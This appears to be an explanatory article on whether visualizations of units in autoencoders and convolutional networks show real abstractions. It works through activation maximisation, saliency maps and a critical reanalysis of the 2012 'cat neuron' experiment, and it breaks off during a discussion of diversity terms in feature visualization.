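# Do pictures of neurons show real abstractions in autoencoders and convolutional networks?

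## How units in autoencoders and image networks are turned into pictures

An artificial neural network for images applies a long series of simple calculations to pixel values. Training adjusts the constants in those calculations, called weights, until the network produces a useful output, such as the name of the object in a photograph or a copy of the photograph. Nobody specifies what the calculations in the middle should compute. To find out, researchers make pictures of what individual parts of a trained network respond to. Many of these pictures resemble familiar things, such as an edge, a wheel or a cat's face, but researchers disagree about how much that resemblance reveals about the computation.

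### Units, layers and channels

The smallest part of a network that researchers visualize is a unit, a single artificial neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. Common choices for the function are the sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the rectifier (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. Units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the pixels as input, and each later layer, up to the output, takes the activations of the layer before it.

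Each filter in a convolutional layer is a small grid of weights that the layer applies at every position of the image or of the layer below. The activations from one filter form a map, called a channel, with the same spatial layout as the image. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) examined a near copy of the 2012 image classifier AlexNet. The fifth convolutional layer of that copy has 256 channels, each a 13 × 13 map. Each of these channels is in effect 169 copies of one detector at different places, and researchers usually treat it as a single unit. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) made most of its pictures for whole channels rather than single positions.

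### Autoencoders, and how to stop them from copying

An autoencoder is a network trained without labels to reproduce its input. An encoder $h$ turns the input $x$ into a list of numbers, the code, and a decoder $g$ turns the code back into an image. Training pushes $g(h(x))$ towards $x$ for every image in the training set. *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders* (Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues, 2010) describes the usual form, in which the encoder is a single layer, $h(x) = s(Wx + b)$ with $s$ the sigmoid, and the decoder is another layer of the same kind. The training error in this form is the squared distance between the image and its reconstruction, or a similar measure.

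If the code is at least as long as the input, an autoencoder can reach zero reconstruction error by copying the input, without learning useful features. With a linear encoder and decoder, any invertible matrix $W$ works, since the decoder can apply $W^{-1}$. Vincent and colleagues point out that the sigmoid hardly prevents this, because small enough weights keep it in its nearly linear range. So reconstruction error alone doesn't favor a unit that detects edges over one with arbitrary weights.

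The traditional way to keep an autoencoder from just copying its input is a bottleneck, a code shorter than the input. Another way is to corrupt the input. *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders* (Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues, 2008) introduced the denoising autoencoder, whose encoder receives a damaged image, for example one with a random subset of pixels set to zero. The error still compares the output with the undamaged original, so copying the input reproduces the damage and increases the error. To do better, the network has to fill in missing pixels from the ones around them, which it can only do by exploiting regularities in the images.

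To make the code sparse, the designer instead adds to the training error a penalty that grows with the code's activity, so that only a small part of the code is active for any one image. The code can then be long, because the penalty discourages the network from copying its input, which would keep most of the code active. Vincent and colleagues also mention that sparse codes can be expected to be easier to interpret, because changing one aspect of the input tends to change every number in a dense compressed code.

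The name "sparse autoencoder" has two uses. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues trained one on pixels, using frames from 10 million YouTube videos, and then examined its own units, one of which responded to faces. Since 2023 the name has mostly meant a tool for studying another network, usually abbreviated to SAE. An SAE takes the other network's activations as input and learns to reconstruct them from a few active features out of many. Each feature is one element of the SAE's code together with the direction it adds to the reconstruction, which is a weighted combination of the other network's units. Conclusions drawn from an SAE about the other network therefore depend on how faithfully its features describe that network.

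### Top images

The simplest way to picture a unit is to show its top images, the ones in a dataset that activate it most. The researcher runs the dataset through the network, records the unit's activation for each image and keeps the images with the highest values, often nine. The method comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from single cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a light bar in certain positions and orientations.

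Top images are real, so they avoid some of the problems described below, but they have others. If a photograph of a bird on a branch activates a unit, the photograph alone cannot show whether the unit responded to the bird or the branch, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) point out in their survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*. The dataset may also lack the most informative images, and the nine highest-activating images may show only one of several things the unit responds to. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) had raised the more basic problem that no rule determines how many images to keep or how to find what they have in common. In practice, the viewer judges what they have in common by eye.

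### Activation maximisation and the linear case

Erhan and colleagues proposed dropping the restriction to existing images. Their method, activation maximisation, searches among all possible images for

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \,:\, \|x\| = \rho} h(x),$$

where $h(x)$ is now the activation of the one unit under study and $\|x\|$ is the length of the image as a vector (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values). The limit $\rho$ is needed because otherwise one could often raise the activation just by turning up the contrast.

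The search uses gradient ascent. The researcher freezes the network's weights and starts from an image of random noise. Backpropagation, which normally computes how to change the weights, here computes the gradient of the activation with respect to each pixel, meaning how much the activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The researcher then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation, rescales the image to length $\rho$, and repeats the cycle until the activation stops rising. The final picture is called the optimised image, or feature visualisation.

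For a unit in the first layer the answer needs no search. Take $h(x) = w \cdot x$, with one weight for each pixel. (Erhan and colleagues maximise the unit's total input before the nonlinear function, so this is exact, apart from a constant that does not affect where the maximum lies.) The dot product equals $\|w\|\,\|x\|\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. Both lengths are fixed, so only the angle can vary, and the cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $x$ points the same way as $w$. Hence

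$$x^* = \rho\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}.$$

The optimised image is the filter, apart from its contrast. Suppose a unit has two input pixels with weights 3 and −4, and $\rho = 1$. Then $x^* = (0.6, -0.8)$ and the activation is $3(0.6) + (-4)(-0.8) = 5$, the most any image of length 1 can produce.

In this case, anyone who has the picture and knows the scale can calculate the unit's activation for every other image. But the picture doesn't show everything the unit responds to. The input $(1, 0)$ looks rather different from $x^*$ and still gives an activation of 3.

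### Why deeper units are harder

A unit further up has no weights on the pixels, so there is no filter to draw. One could try combining the filters of the layer below in proportion to the unit's weights on them, and researchers have done so, but this skips the nonlinear functions in between. Erhan and colleagues work out what the skipping costs. Let a second-layer unit compute $h(x) = \sum_k v_k\, s(w_k \cdot x)$, where $w_k$ are the first-layer filters and $v_k$ the unit's weights on them. Its gradient is

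$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial x} = \sum_k v_k\, s'(w_k \cdot x)\, w_k .$$

The gradient is a blend of first-layer filters, and each filter's share depends on the slope $s'$ of the sigmoid, which varies with the image. When a first-layer unit is near 0 or 1, the slope is close to zero and the unit's filter contributes almost nothing. If no unit saturates in this way, the gradient points roughly along the simple blend $\sum_k v_k w_k$. Otherwise, the direction of ascent changes with the image.

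The activation can therefore have several separate peaks, and gradient ascent climbs only one, depending on the starting noise. The peak also no longer determines the activation elsewhere, as it did in the linear case. Olah and colleagues optimised a single image for one channel of GoogLeNet, a classifier. It showed eyes and downward curves, which might suggest that the channel detects the tops of dogs' heads. They then optimised several images together, with an extra term that rewarded differences between them. Some of these had no eyes and one had upward curves, so fur texture was a better guess. The dataset images that activated the channel supported this guess, including a photograph of a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

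### From noise to recognisable images

Activation maximisation, run on a large convolutional network as described, mostly produces patterns nobody recognises. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that a classifier labels as a bell pepper, although only fine-grained noise is visible. The image still meets the method's criterion for success because it produces a very high activation.

Researchers only partly understand why fine patterns dominate. Olah and colleagues attribute them partly to layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring ones, which imprint a checkerboard on the gradient as it passes back to the pixels. Yosinski and colleagues tentatively propose another explanation, which starts in the first layer. Natural images contain much more coarse variation than fine variation, and in their measurements the five edge filters for the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90,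 against 5.4 for the five finest. The next layer may therefore need larger weights on fine detail for it to have any effect. The gradient passes back through those weights, which would exaggerate fine detail in every step of the ascent.

Researchers address this by restricting or penalising the images the search may produce, which they call regularisation. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, pictured a classifier's output units by maximising the class score minus a penalty, $S_c(I) - \lambda \|I\|_2^2$, which discourages extreme pixel values. For a linear unit, the result is still the filter, up to scale, because the maximum of $w \cdot x - \lambda\|x\|^2$ lies at $w/(2\lambda)$. But in a deep network, different penalties lead to visibly different pictures.

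Yosinski and colleagues alternate between a step up the gradient and a clean-up operation $r$:

$$x \leftarrow r\!\left(x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}\right),$$

with $a$ the activation and $\eta$ the step size. Their operations shrink all pixel values slightly, blur the image, or set to zero the pixels that are faint or contribute little. Blurring removes the noise directly, though it also suppresses real edges. Jitter gets at the noise another way. Olah and colleagues shift the image by up to 16 pixels before each step, rescale it by up to 5 per cent and rotate it by up to 5 degrees, all at random, so a pattern that works only at one exact alignment gains little.

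The strongest method uses a learned image prior, a second network that has learned from real photographs what images tend to look like. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a generator network that turns a code into a realistic image. They searched over codes instead of pixels, so every candidate was an image the generator could produce, and the results look close to photographs.

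### How much of the picture comes from the prior

Recognisability therefore has two possible sources. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues contains a formula that makes this explicit. Leaving out a term for random noise, each step of the search is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x_t)}{\partial x_t} + \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial \log p(x_t)}{\partial x_t}.$$

The $\epsilon_1$ term moves the image towards whatever activates the chosen unit $y$ more than its neighbours. The $\epsilon_2$ term moves it towards generally plausible images, regardless of the unit. With $\epsilon_2 = 0$, the result is noise. A viewer sees only the final image, which does not show which term produced which of its properties.

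Researchers also choose the settings by eye. Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of their regularisers and chose four after reviewing the images. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues picked the settings that gave the best-looking pictures, and reported no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognisable the image was. This counts against treating a clear picture as a sign that a unit is well understood.

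The same group tested whether their pictures reflected the prior rather than the units. They trained three classifiers, each on 1,000 classes of ordinary photographs and 1,000 classes of altered ones. The altered photographs were cut into quarters and reassembled at random for the first classifier, had their colour channels swapped for the second, and were blurred for the third. The generator stayed the same. Pictures of the output units for altered classes were cut up, miscoloured or blurred, and those for ordinary classes mostly were not. So the prior does not force whole objects, natural colours or sharp outlines onto a unit that learned from images without them.

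This is good evidence for output units, whose classes the experimenters knew in advance. It is weaker evidence for units in the middle of a network, because nobody knows what those units stand for. The prior also produced poor pictures of human and animal faces, and picture quality fell when the network under study differed in design from the one used to train the generator. Three years later, Nguyen and colleagues still listed the source of the content in such pictures as an open problem.

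### Saliency maps

Top images and optimised images describe a unit. A saliency map describes one input: it marks the pixels that most affect a chosen output or unit for that particular image. Simonyan and colleagues introduce it through the linear case as well. If a class score is $S_c(I) = w_c \cdot I + b_c$, the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network's score is not linear, but close to a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

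$$S_c(I) \approx w \cdot I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

The map shows, at each pixel, the largest absolute value of the gradient $w$ across the three colour channels. Computing it takes a single backward pass through the network. Activation maximisation uses the same gradient to change the image.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still presents the method in this form and describes a bright pixel as one the network is "looking at". That description goes further than the definition supports, because a gradient measures the effect of a small change in a pixel, which can differ from what the pixel contributes now. In the linear case, a pixel with value 0 adds nothing to the score but can still be the brightest point on the map if its weight is large enough.

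Simonyan and colleagues had evidence that the maps fall on the right objects. They used the maps to place bounding boxes in a 2013 localisation contest and reached an error of 46.4 per cent. The winner reached 29.9 per cent with a system that, unlike theirs, was trained on object positions. The boxes also depended partly on a separate colour-based segmentation step, which spread the maps' bright spots over the rest of the object.

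Pixel-level maps are noisy. A popular variant, Grad-CAM, works on the channels of a late convolutional layer instead. It averages the gradient of the class score over each channel's map to get one weight per channel. It then multiplies each map by its weight, adds up the results, and keeps only the positive values. This gives a coarse heatmap, which the researcher enlarges to the size of the image.

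### What counts as an abstraction

*Feature Visualization* (2017), a Google Research blog post announcing the article by Olah and colleagues, uses "abstractions" for everything a network builds up over its layers, from edges through textures and patterns to parts of objects. A narrower definition is more useful for judging the pictures. Under it, a unit represents an abstraction if it responds to a category of things across changes of position, size, pose and appearance. An edge filter in the first layer fails this test because it responds to one arrangement of light and dark.

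A channel that Yosinski and colleagues found in their fifth convolutional layer comes much closer. It responded to human faces, a cat's face and lions' faces, and kept responding when they varied scale, pose, lighting and surroundings in front of a webcam, although the training data had no class for faces. The design explains part of this, since a convolutional channel applies the same filter everywhere and so detects its pattern at any position. The autoencoder of Le and colleagues did not share weights across positions, so it had to learn to recognise a pattern in different places. An optimised image shows only one face in one pose, so researchers have to vary the input and record the unit's response to establish its range.

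### Four claims that often travel together

When someone calls a unit a face detector on the strength of a picture, up to four different claims may be in play:

1. The picture looks like a face.
2. The unit responds to faces.
3. The unit responds only to faces.
4. The network uses the unit as a sign that a face is present.

Other viewers can check whether a picture looks like a face. Testing whether the unit responds to faces requires measuring its activation on many images with and without them. It is much harder to establish that the unit responds only to faces, because that claim covers everything else the unit might ever receive. In the network of Yosinski and colleagues, the top nine images for one channel all showed dogs' faces, but the channel also responded to flowers on a blanket. The direct test of whether the network uses the unit is to change the unit's activation and see what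 happens to the output, for example by ablation, which sets the activation to zero or a constant. The output is a reconstruction in an autoencoder and a set of class scores in a classifier, so "use" means something different in each.

Published descriptions often shift from one claim to another. Le and colleagues wrote that their top images and optimised image "confirm that the tested neuron indeed learns the concept of faces". They had separately scored the unit on labelled photographs, and that score is evidence of how it responds. The pictures also show that its preferred images look like faces. Yosinski and colleagues went further and explained that their network had learned to identify faces and text because these are useful partial information for a later classification. This is a claim about how the network uses the channels, but they based it on watching activations and optimised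 images, without switching any channels off.

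## What the autoencoder experiments of 2009 and 2012 measured

Much of the early evidence that single units in autoencoders respond to recognisable things comes from two projects. In 2009, Erhan and colleagues introduced activation maximisation, applied it to small networks and judged the pictures mostly by eye. In work presented in 2012, Le and colleagues used a far larger network and a set of labelled photographs, so they could also measure how well a unit distinguished faces from other things.

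### Digits and small image patches

Erhan and colleagues wanted "good qualitative interpretations" of the higher layers. They trained two kinds of network, each with three hidden layers. One was a stack of denoising autoencoders, in which each new autoencoder learns to reconstruct the code of the one below it. The other was a deep belief net, which models how probable each image is. A researcher can also run a deep belief net backwards by fixing one unit at 1 and having the network generate images consistent with that value.

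The training data were two simple sets of images. One held 2.5 million handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels each, made by distorting digits from the standard MNIST collection. The other held 100,000 patches of natural photographs, 12 × 12 pixels each. The networks behind the digit pictures were trained without labels, but labels influenced them indirectly, because Erhan and colleagues chose settings such as the number of units by how well the networks later classified digits.

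For each unit, Erhan and colleagues ran the search from nine different noise images and kept the result with the highest activation. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern and similar activations, even for units in the third layer. This surprised them, since the activation of such a deep unit could have many peaks. They wrote that either they had been lucky every time or the activation tends to have one dominant peak for these networks and data. If it does, one optimised image shows fairly well what activates the unit most, but not what else activates it.

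The researchers partly checked whether the search just finds patterns that excite the whole layer. They fed the image optimised for each unit to the other units as well, and drew the activations as a grid, with one row per image and one column per unit. A unit that responds mainly to its own image produces a high value on the diagonal and low values in the rest of its column. The diagonal stood out, so the search probably does not just find patterns that excite the whole layer.

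But the grid contains only optimised images. A unit could respond to none of the patterns optimised for neighbouring units and still respond to several unrelated kinds of digit. Erhan and colleagues also rescaled the values to remove the effect of units that respond to very many patterns, so the grid can't show how common those units were.

Pictures of some third-layer units looked like "pseudo-digits" when the network was trained on digits, and some looked like corners when it was trained on natural patches. Judging a network by eye can be misleading. The deep belief net's first-layer filters looked like a poor model of natural images, and Erhan and colleagues say they might have dismissed the network if they had looked only at that layer. Its second layer contained clean edge and grating patterns.

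### Optimised images against generated ones

The deep belief net also let them compare two ways of picturing the same unit. A unit's activation in this network is, approximately, the probability $p(h=1 \mid x)$ that the unit is on, given the image $x$. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(h=1 \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid h=1)\,p(h=1)}{p(x)}.$$

Activation maximisation searches for the image that makes the left side as large as possible. The sampling method fixes the unit at 1 and draws images from $p(x \mid h=1)$. Erhan and colleagues show that the two methods agree if nearly all of $p(x \mid h=1)$ is concentrated on a single image.

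In practice the pictures differed. The average of the generated images nearly always had the shape of a digit, while the optimised images looked more like parts of digits. A possible reason is that the formula divides by $p(x)$, which discounts what digits have in common and favours what sets this unit's images apart. Erhan and colleagues thought that the parts might describe the single unit more accurately, since a generated digit also depends on all the other units. They conceded that they had no objective measure for comparing the methods, but leaned towards activation maximisation because its pictures were sharper and more interesting.

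Erhan and colleagues also reported that different random starts stopped agreeing on natural patches of 20 × 20 pixels, where the search no longer settled on a single best pattern. They attributed this to the greater variety of natural patches. The number of pixels can't be the whole reason, because the digit images are larger. Erhan and colleagues doubted that units would still have a simple description as images grew, though they hoped convolutional networks might do better.

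### A network trained on ten million video frames

Le and colleagues took one 200 × 200 pixel frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a network on the frames for three days, using 1,000 machines. The network had about 1 billion weights, more than ten times as many as other large networks of the time.

Its nine layers form three identical stages. The first layer of a stage applies filters to small regions of 18 × 18 pixels. In the second, each pooling unit squares the filter outputs in a 5 × 5 neighbourhood, adds the squares and takes the square root of the sum. The third evens out contrast by subtracting the average of nearby outputs and dividing by their typical size.

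Within each stage, training adjusts the encoding weights $W_1$, which turn an input $x$ into a list of filter outputs $f = W_1^T x$, and the decoding weights $W_2$, which turn $f$ back into an estimate of $x$. The aim is to make the following sum as small as possible, added up over all training examples:

$$\| x - W_2 f \|^2 + \lambda \sum_{j} \sqrt{\epsilon + \sum_{r \in P_j} f_r^2}.$$

Here $P_j$ is the set of filters that the $j$-th pooling unit covers, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Each pooling unit gives its filters the same fixed weight, set to 1 here for simplicity. The first term is the usual reconstruction error. The second term, which Le and colleagues weighted by $\lambda = 0.1$, is a sparsity penalty on pools of filters rather than single filters.

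Suppose two filters each output 1 for some image. The penalty is $\sqrt{1+1} \approx 1.41$ (leaving out $\epsilon$) if they belong to the same pool, and $1 + 1 = 2$ if they belong to separate pools. Training therefore favours pools whose filters respond to the same images. The output of such a pool changes little when the image shifts from one filter's preferred pattern to its neighbour's, which is how the network can learn to tolerate changes of position and shape.

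Nothing in this objective refers to faces, and faces weren't especially common in the data either. Le and colleagues cut 100,000 patches of 60 × 60 pixels at random from the frames, and a standard face detector found a face in fewer than 3 per cent of them.

### How well the best neuron detected faces

To look for a neuron that detects faces, Le and colleagues put together 37,000 test images: 13,026 photographs of faces from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection, and 23,974 random pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each neuron, they found the lowest and highest activation on these images and set 20 evenly spaced thresholds in between. An image counted as a face if the neuron's activation was above the threshold. The neuron's score was its accuracy at the best of the 20 thresholds, and the best neuron in the network scored 81.7 per cent.

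That sounds higher than it is. Most of the test images contain no face, so a program that always answers "no face" is right for 23,974 of 37,000, or 64.8 per cent. It is wrong for the other 35.2 per cent, and a more telling figure is the share of this error that a detector removes. For the best neuron it is

$$\frac{81.7 - 64.8}{100 - 64.8} \approx 0.48.$$

The neuron misclassifies about 6,800 images, compared with 13,026 for the constant answer. Le and colleagues ran the same test for human bodies and cat faces, with the same ratio of positive to negative images. The table gives accuracies, with the share of error removed in brackets.

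| Detector | Faces | Human bodies | Cat faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 64.8% (0) | 64.8% (0) | 64.8% (0) |
| Best neuron, random weights | 67.0% (6%) | 66.5% (5%) | 66.0% (3%) |
| Best neuron in the first layer | 71.0% (18%) | 67.2% (7%) | 67.1% (7%) |
| Ordinary deep autoencoder, 3 layers | 72.3% (21%) | 71.2% (18%) | 67.5% (8%) |
| Best neuron, trained without face images | 72.5% (22%) | not tested | not tested |
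| Best of 100,000 linear filters | 74.0% (26%) | 68.1% (9%) | 67.8% (9%) |
| Best neuron | 81.7% (48%) | 76.7% (34%) | 74.8% (28%) |

(Le and colleagues give some of the body and cat figures twice, with differences of up to 0.6 points.)

The linear filters are the simplest baseline. Each is a random patch from the training images, and its output for a test image is how closely the two match, pixel by pixel. One such patch reaches 74.0 per cent on faces, so more than half of the neuron's advantage over the constant answer can be achieved without a deep network. For bodies and cats, patch matching barely works and accounts for less than a third of the neuron's advantage.

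Le and colleagues also trained more conventional deep autoencoders, with sigmoid units, on the same scale of hardware. These did worse than the best patch on faces and about as badly as the patch on cats. So learning to reconstruct images is not enough to produce a good face or cat detector. The pooling and the contrast normalisation seem to matter, and removing only the normalisation lowered the face score from 81.7 to 78.5 per cent.

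### What the controls establish

Two of the controls address whether the network learned its face neuron. The best neuron in the same architecture with random weights reached only 67.0 per cent. Le and colleagues then removed every training frame in which a face detector found a face and retrained the network, and the best neuron's score fell to 72.5 per cent.

These comparisons split the 16.9 points by which the face neuron beats the constant answer. The untrained architecture accounts for 2.2 of them, training on frames without detected faces for another 5.5, and having faces in the training data for the remaining 9.2. This is good evidence that the neuron's selectivity depends on the network's training data. The split is rough, since the face detector will have missed some faces and the removed frames also contained hair, shoulders and rooms. Le and colleagues don't report how many frames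 were left.

Not every network with random weights would score low. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, found face-selective units in randomly initialised networks of a different design.

### Best of many, on the test set

Le and colleagues chose both the neuron and its threshold on the same images that they used to report its accuracy, and they don't discuss this. It is normally a serious fault, because the best score among many candidates is partly due to luck. Here it probably inflated the accuracy only slightly. With 37,000 test images, chance moves an accuracy near 80 per cent by about 0.2 percentage points in either direction, so even the luckiest of a million equally good neurons would gain only about one point. The best neuron in the random network was chosen in the same way, and luck added little to its accuracy.

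Researchers who study SAEs face the same problem on a larger scale. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* that a larger pool of candidates inflates the best match between features and human labels, so they subtract the score of an untrained SAE. They use a different score, but subtracting the untrained network's accuracies from the 2012 results in the same way leaves 14.7 points for faces, 10.2 for bodies and 8.8 for cats.

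Le and colleagues used a labelled set to search for a unit that responds to faces, and reported the one that did best. This selection limits what we can infer about the rest of the network. They don't say how many other units came close, or what a unit picked at random responds to.

### Faces and distractors from different collections

More worryingly, the faces and distractors in the test came from different collections, which Le and colleagues also don't discuss. Photographs in a face collection tend to share a framing, a distance from the camera and a type of background. A neuron that responded to any of these would score well even if it didn't respond to the faces themselves.

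The controls are evidence against the neuron relying on some general difference between the collections. The network trained without faces should have learned such a difference too, but it did much worse. The controls don't rule out cues that disappear along with the faces, such as skin colour or the outline of a head on shoulders. Testing for those would require pictures that have the cue but no face, such as people seen from behind.

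The body test is better controlled than the face test. Its positive and negative images both came from one benchmark of black-and-white photographs, so differences in colour or origin can't explain the score. The best neuron removed 34 per cent of the error, compared with 9 per cent for the best linear filter and 5 per cent for random weights. This may be the most convincing result in the paper, although Le and colleagues did not retrain the network without images of bodies. The cat test has the same weakness as the face test, because its cats came from a cat dataset and its distractors from ImageNet.

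### Responding to faces and responding only to faces

The histograms of activations show that the neuron mostly gives values above zero for faces and below zero for other images, with some overlap. So the claim that the unit responds to faces holds up. The claim that it responds only to faces does not, at least not in any strict sense, since about 18 per cent of its answers are wrong. (Some of those errors may be unfair to the neuron, because random ImageNet photographs can contain people.)

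The proportion of faces among the images also affects how many of the neuron's detections are correct. More than a third of the test images are faces, compared with at most roughly 3 per cent of patches from the training frames. If 3 per cent of patches were faces and the neuron erred equally often on faces and distractors, then out of 1,000 patches it would correctly flag about 25 faces and wrongly flag about 178 other patches. Only about one flagged patch in eight would be a face. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more faces.

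The 48 images that Le and colleagues show as activating the neuron most also come from the test set, which they had stocked with 13,026 faces. The top 48 of the ten million training frames would have shown more about the unit's range. The optimised image does not depend on any dataset, and for the face neuron it looks like a face. But it is one picture without a score, and it adds nothing to the measurement of how the neuron responds to other inputs. Le and colleagues mention that the search for this image can stop at a local optimum and that top images can reflect noise.

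To test invariance, they shifted and rescaled 10 face images and plotted the neuron's average response. For rotation in depth, they used 10 sequences, each showing one person turning their head. They describe the neuron as robust to all three changes. Such tests distinguish an abstraction from a fixed template, and they matter more here because the network shares no weights between positions. However, ten faces are very few, and an average can hide a face on which the neuron fails. They also didn't put other objects through the same changes, which would have shown whether the response stayed specific to faces.

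### Whether the network used its features

No one switched the face neuron off to test whether the network used it. Le and colleagues came closest with a classification experiment, in which they added a classifier on top of the network and trained the whole system on labelled ImageNet photographs. With 22,000 categories, the network reached 15.8 per cent accuracy, against 9.3 per cent for the best earlier result. The same network reached 13.6 per cent when it started from random weights, without training on the unlabelled images. Unsupervised training therefore added 2.2 percentage points, about a third of the improvement over the earlier result.

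This is evidence that the learned features as a whole were useful, but we can't infer anything about a single neuron from it. The further training changed the weights in every layer, so there may no longer have been a face neuron after it.

### The "cat neuron"

Le and colleagues open their paper by asking whether a network can learn a face detector from unlabelled images, but the public heard about cats. Dean and Ng (2012), two of the researchers, wrote in *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.*, a post on Google's blog, that one of the neurons had "learned to respond strongly to pictures of... cats". They wrote that the network had "discovered" what a cat looked like without seeing any image labelled as a cat.

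Dean and Ng's post is accurate about the neuron's response and about labels during training. But they do not mention that the researchers later used labelled cat pictures to find the neuron, and they do not give its accuracy. The cat neuron scored 74.8 per cent against a baseline of 64.8, the lowest score of the three neurons. Dean and Ng also credited the unlabelled data with the 70 per cent relative improvement in classification, but on the paper's figures, the network achieved most of that improvement without the unlabelled data.

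News reports then made the claim about the computer rather than the neuron. *Google teaching computers to mimic human brain*, a news story based on the post, said the computer "discovered for itself what a cat looked like". One outlet, the technology news site HEXUS, looked at the pictures critically and remarked that the optimised face was much more distinct than the optimised cat or body.

### Masked autoencoders and other current models

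The usual image autoencoder today is the masked autoencoder. It cuts an image into patches, hides most of them and learns to fill them in from the rest, much as a denoising autoencoder fills in missing pixels. It keeps a list of numbers for each patch and repeatedly mixes information between patches.

*Self-Guided Masked Autoencoder* (2025) reports that masked autoencoders trained without labels group the patches of an image by visual pattern, such as texture, which is well short of a category like "cat". But *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (2026) found that even individual patches separate by object class, and attributes this to the mixing, which spreads class information over the whole image. Both results concern the full list of numbers for a patch. That list can contain class information without any one unit standing for a class, so the results neither support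 nor contradict the idea of a cat neuron.

Researchers who want something more specific now usually train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the network's activations and study its features. *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning* (2024) applied a related method to a masked autoencoder trained on microscope images. Some of the features corresponded to simple things such as light leaks or dead cells, and others correlated with cell types or genetic changes. Domain experts judged the features, which is better than relying on the researchers' own impressions.

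*Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Dokme and Vishwanath, 2026) shows that a common measure of whether a feature stands for one thing can easily mislead. The measure is how similar the clips that activate the feature most are to each other. Dokme and Vishwanath used it to compare SAE features from VideoMAE, a masked autoencoder for video, with features from DINOv2, an image network that also learns without labels. VideoMAE scored about 0.97 and DINOv2 between 0.32 and 0.37.

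However, this measure computes similarity from each network's own representation, so a network that represents all clips as nearly alike will score high on any set of clips. When Dokme and Vishwanath measured similarity with a third network, CLIP, both networks scored about 0.68. They argue that a gap which disappears under a different measure is poor evidence that one network's features are cleaner, though they don't claim that CLIP is neutral.

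They also checked features against labels for the 174 kinds of action in the videos, such as pushing something from left to right. Among the eight clips that most activated a feature of the standard SAE, an average of only 1.36 shared the most common action, and the lowest possible value is 1. These features mostly do not respond to the action, and some seem to respond to scenes or surfaces instead.

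In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) gave top images a harder test. They showed a language model the top images for an SAE feature and asked it which of two new, similar-looking photographs would activate the feature more. For bird photographs and DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, the language model was right 66.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Adding images with low activations raised this to 73.0 per cent. The top images alone often did not show whether a feature responded to, say, the presence of a pattern or its density.

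Klotz and colleagues dealt with the confound in the 2012 face test. They generated pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one, and checked whether the features matched to that attribute changed as expected. Larger SAEs matched the human labels better but tended to respond less reliably to the edits.

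## The view that the pictures show real structure in the network

The case for the face neuron of Le and colleagues rested on one accuracy score and a few pictures. Chris Olah, who worked on this at Google and later at OpenAI and Anthropic, and his collaborators argue that some units have much stronger evidence behind them, and that pictures are a sound part of that evidence. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) call a unit a "meaningful feature" if it genuinely responds to a property of the input that people can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear. They report that thousands of hours studying single neurons convinced them that units or directions are typically meaningful in this sense. They also accept that some units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

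### Causes and things that accompany them

*Feature Visualization* gives the group's main reason for optimising images instead of only collecting photographs. In a photograph, whatever a unit responds to appears alongside other things. Activation maximisation changes pixels only in ways that raise the activation or satisfy the regulariser, so it does not specifically favour things that merely accompany the cause.

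An early example is *Inceptionism*, the blog post that introduced the technique later known as DeepDream. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) optimised images for a classifier's "dumbbell" class and got dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They suggested that the network might never have been trained on a dumbbell without an arm holding it. The training photographs would also have shown the arms, but not whether the class score depended on them. The optimised images are evidence that adding an arm raises the score, though not that the network needs one to recognise a dumbbell. The researchers are also unlikely to have seen arms through wishful thinking, because they expected dumbbells alone.

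Optimised images can also reveal responses that top images miss. Yosinski and colleagues found a dog-face channel that also responded to flowers. No flowers appeared in its top nine images, but they were partly visible in its optimised images.

A single optimised image may still show only one of several things that activate a unit, as in the case of the supposed dog-head channel that turned out to respond to fur. The extra term that *Feature Visualization* uses to make several images differ works as follows. For each image, the researcher computes how strongly each pair of channels in a layer is active at the same places:

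$$G_{ij} = \sum_{x,y} a_i(x,y)\,a_j(x,y),$$

where $a_i(x,y)$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $(x,y)$. The resulting table $G$ describes the patterns in the image but not where they are. The diversity term compares the tables of every pair of images $p$ and $q$:

$$C = -\sum_{p}\sum_{q \neq p} \frac{G_p \cdot G_q}{\|G_p\|\,\|G_q\|}.$$

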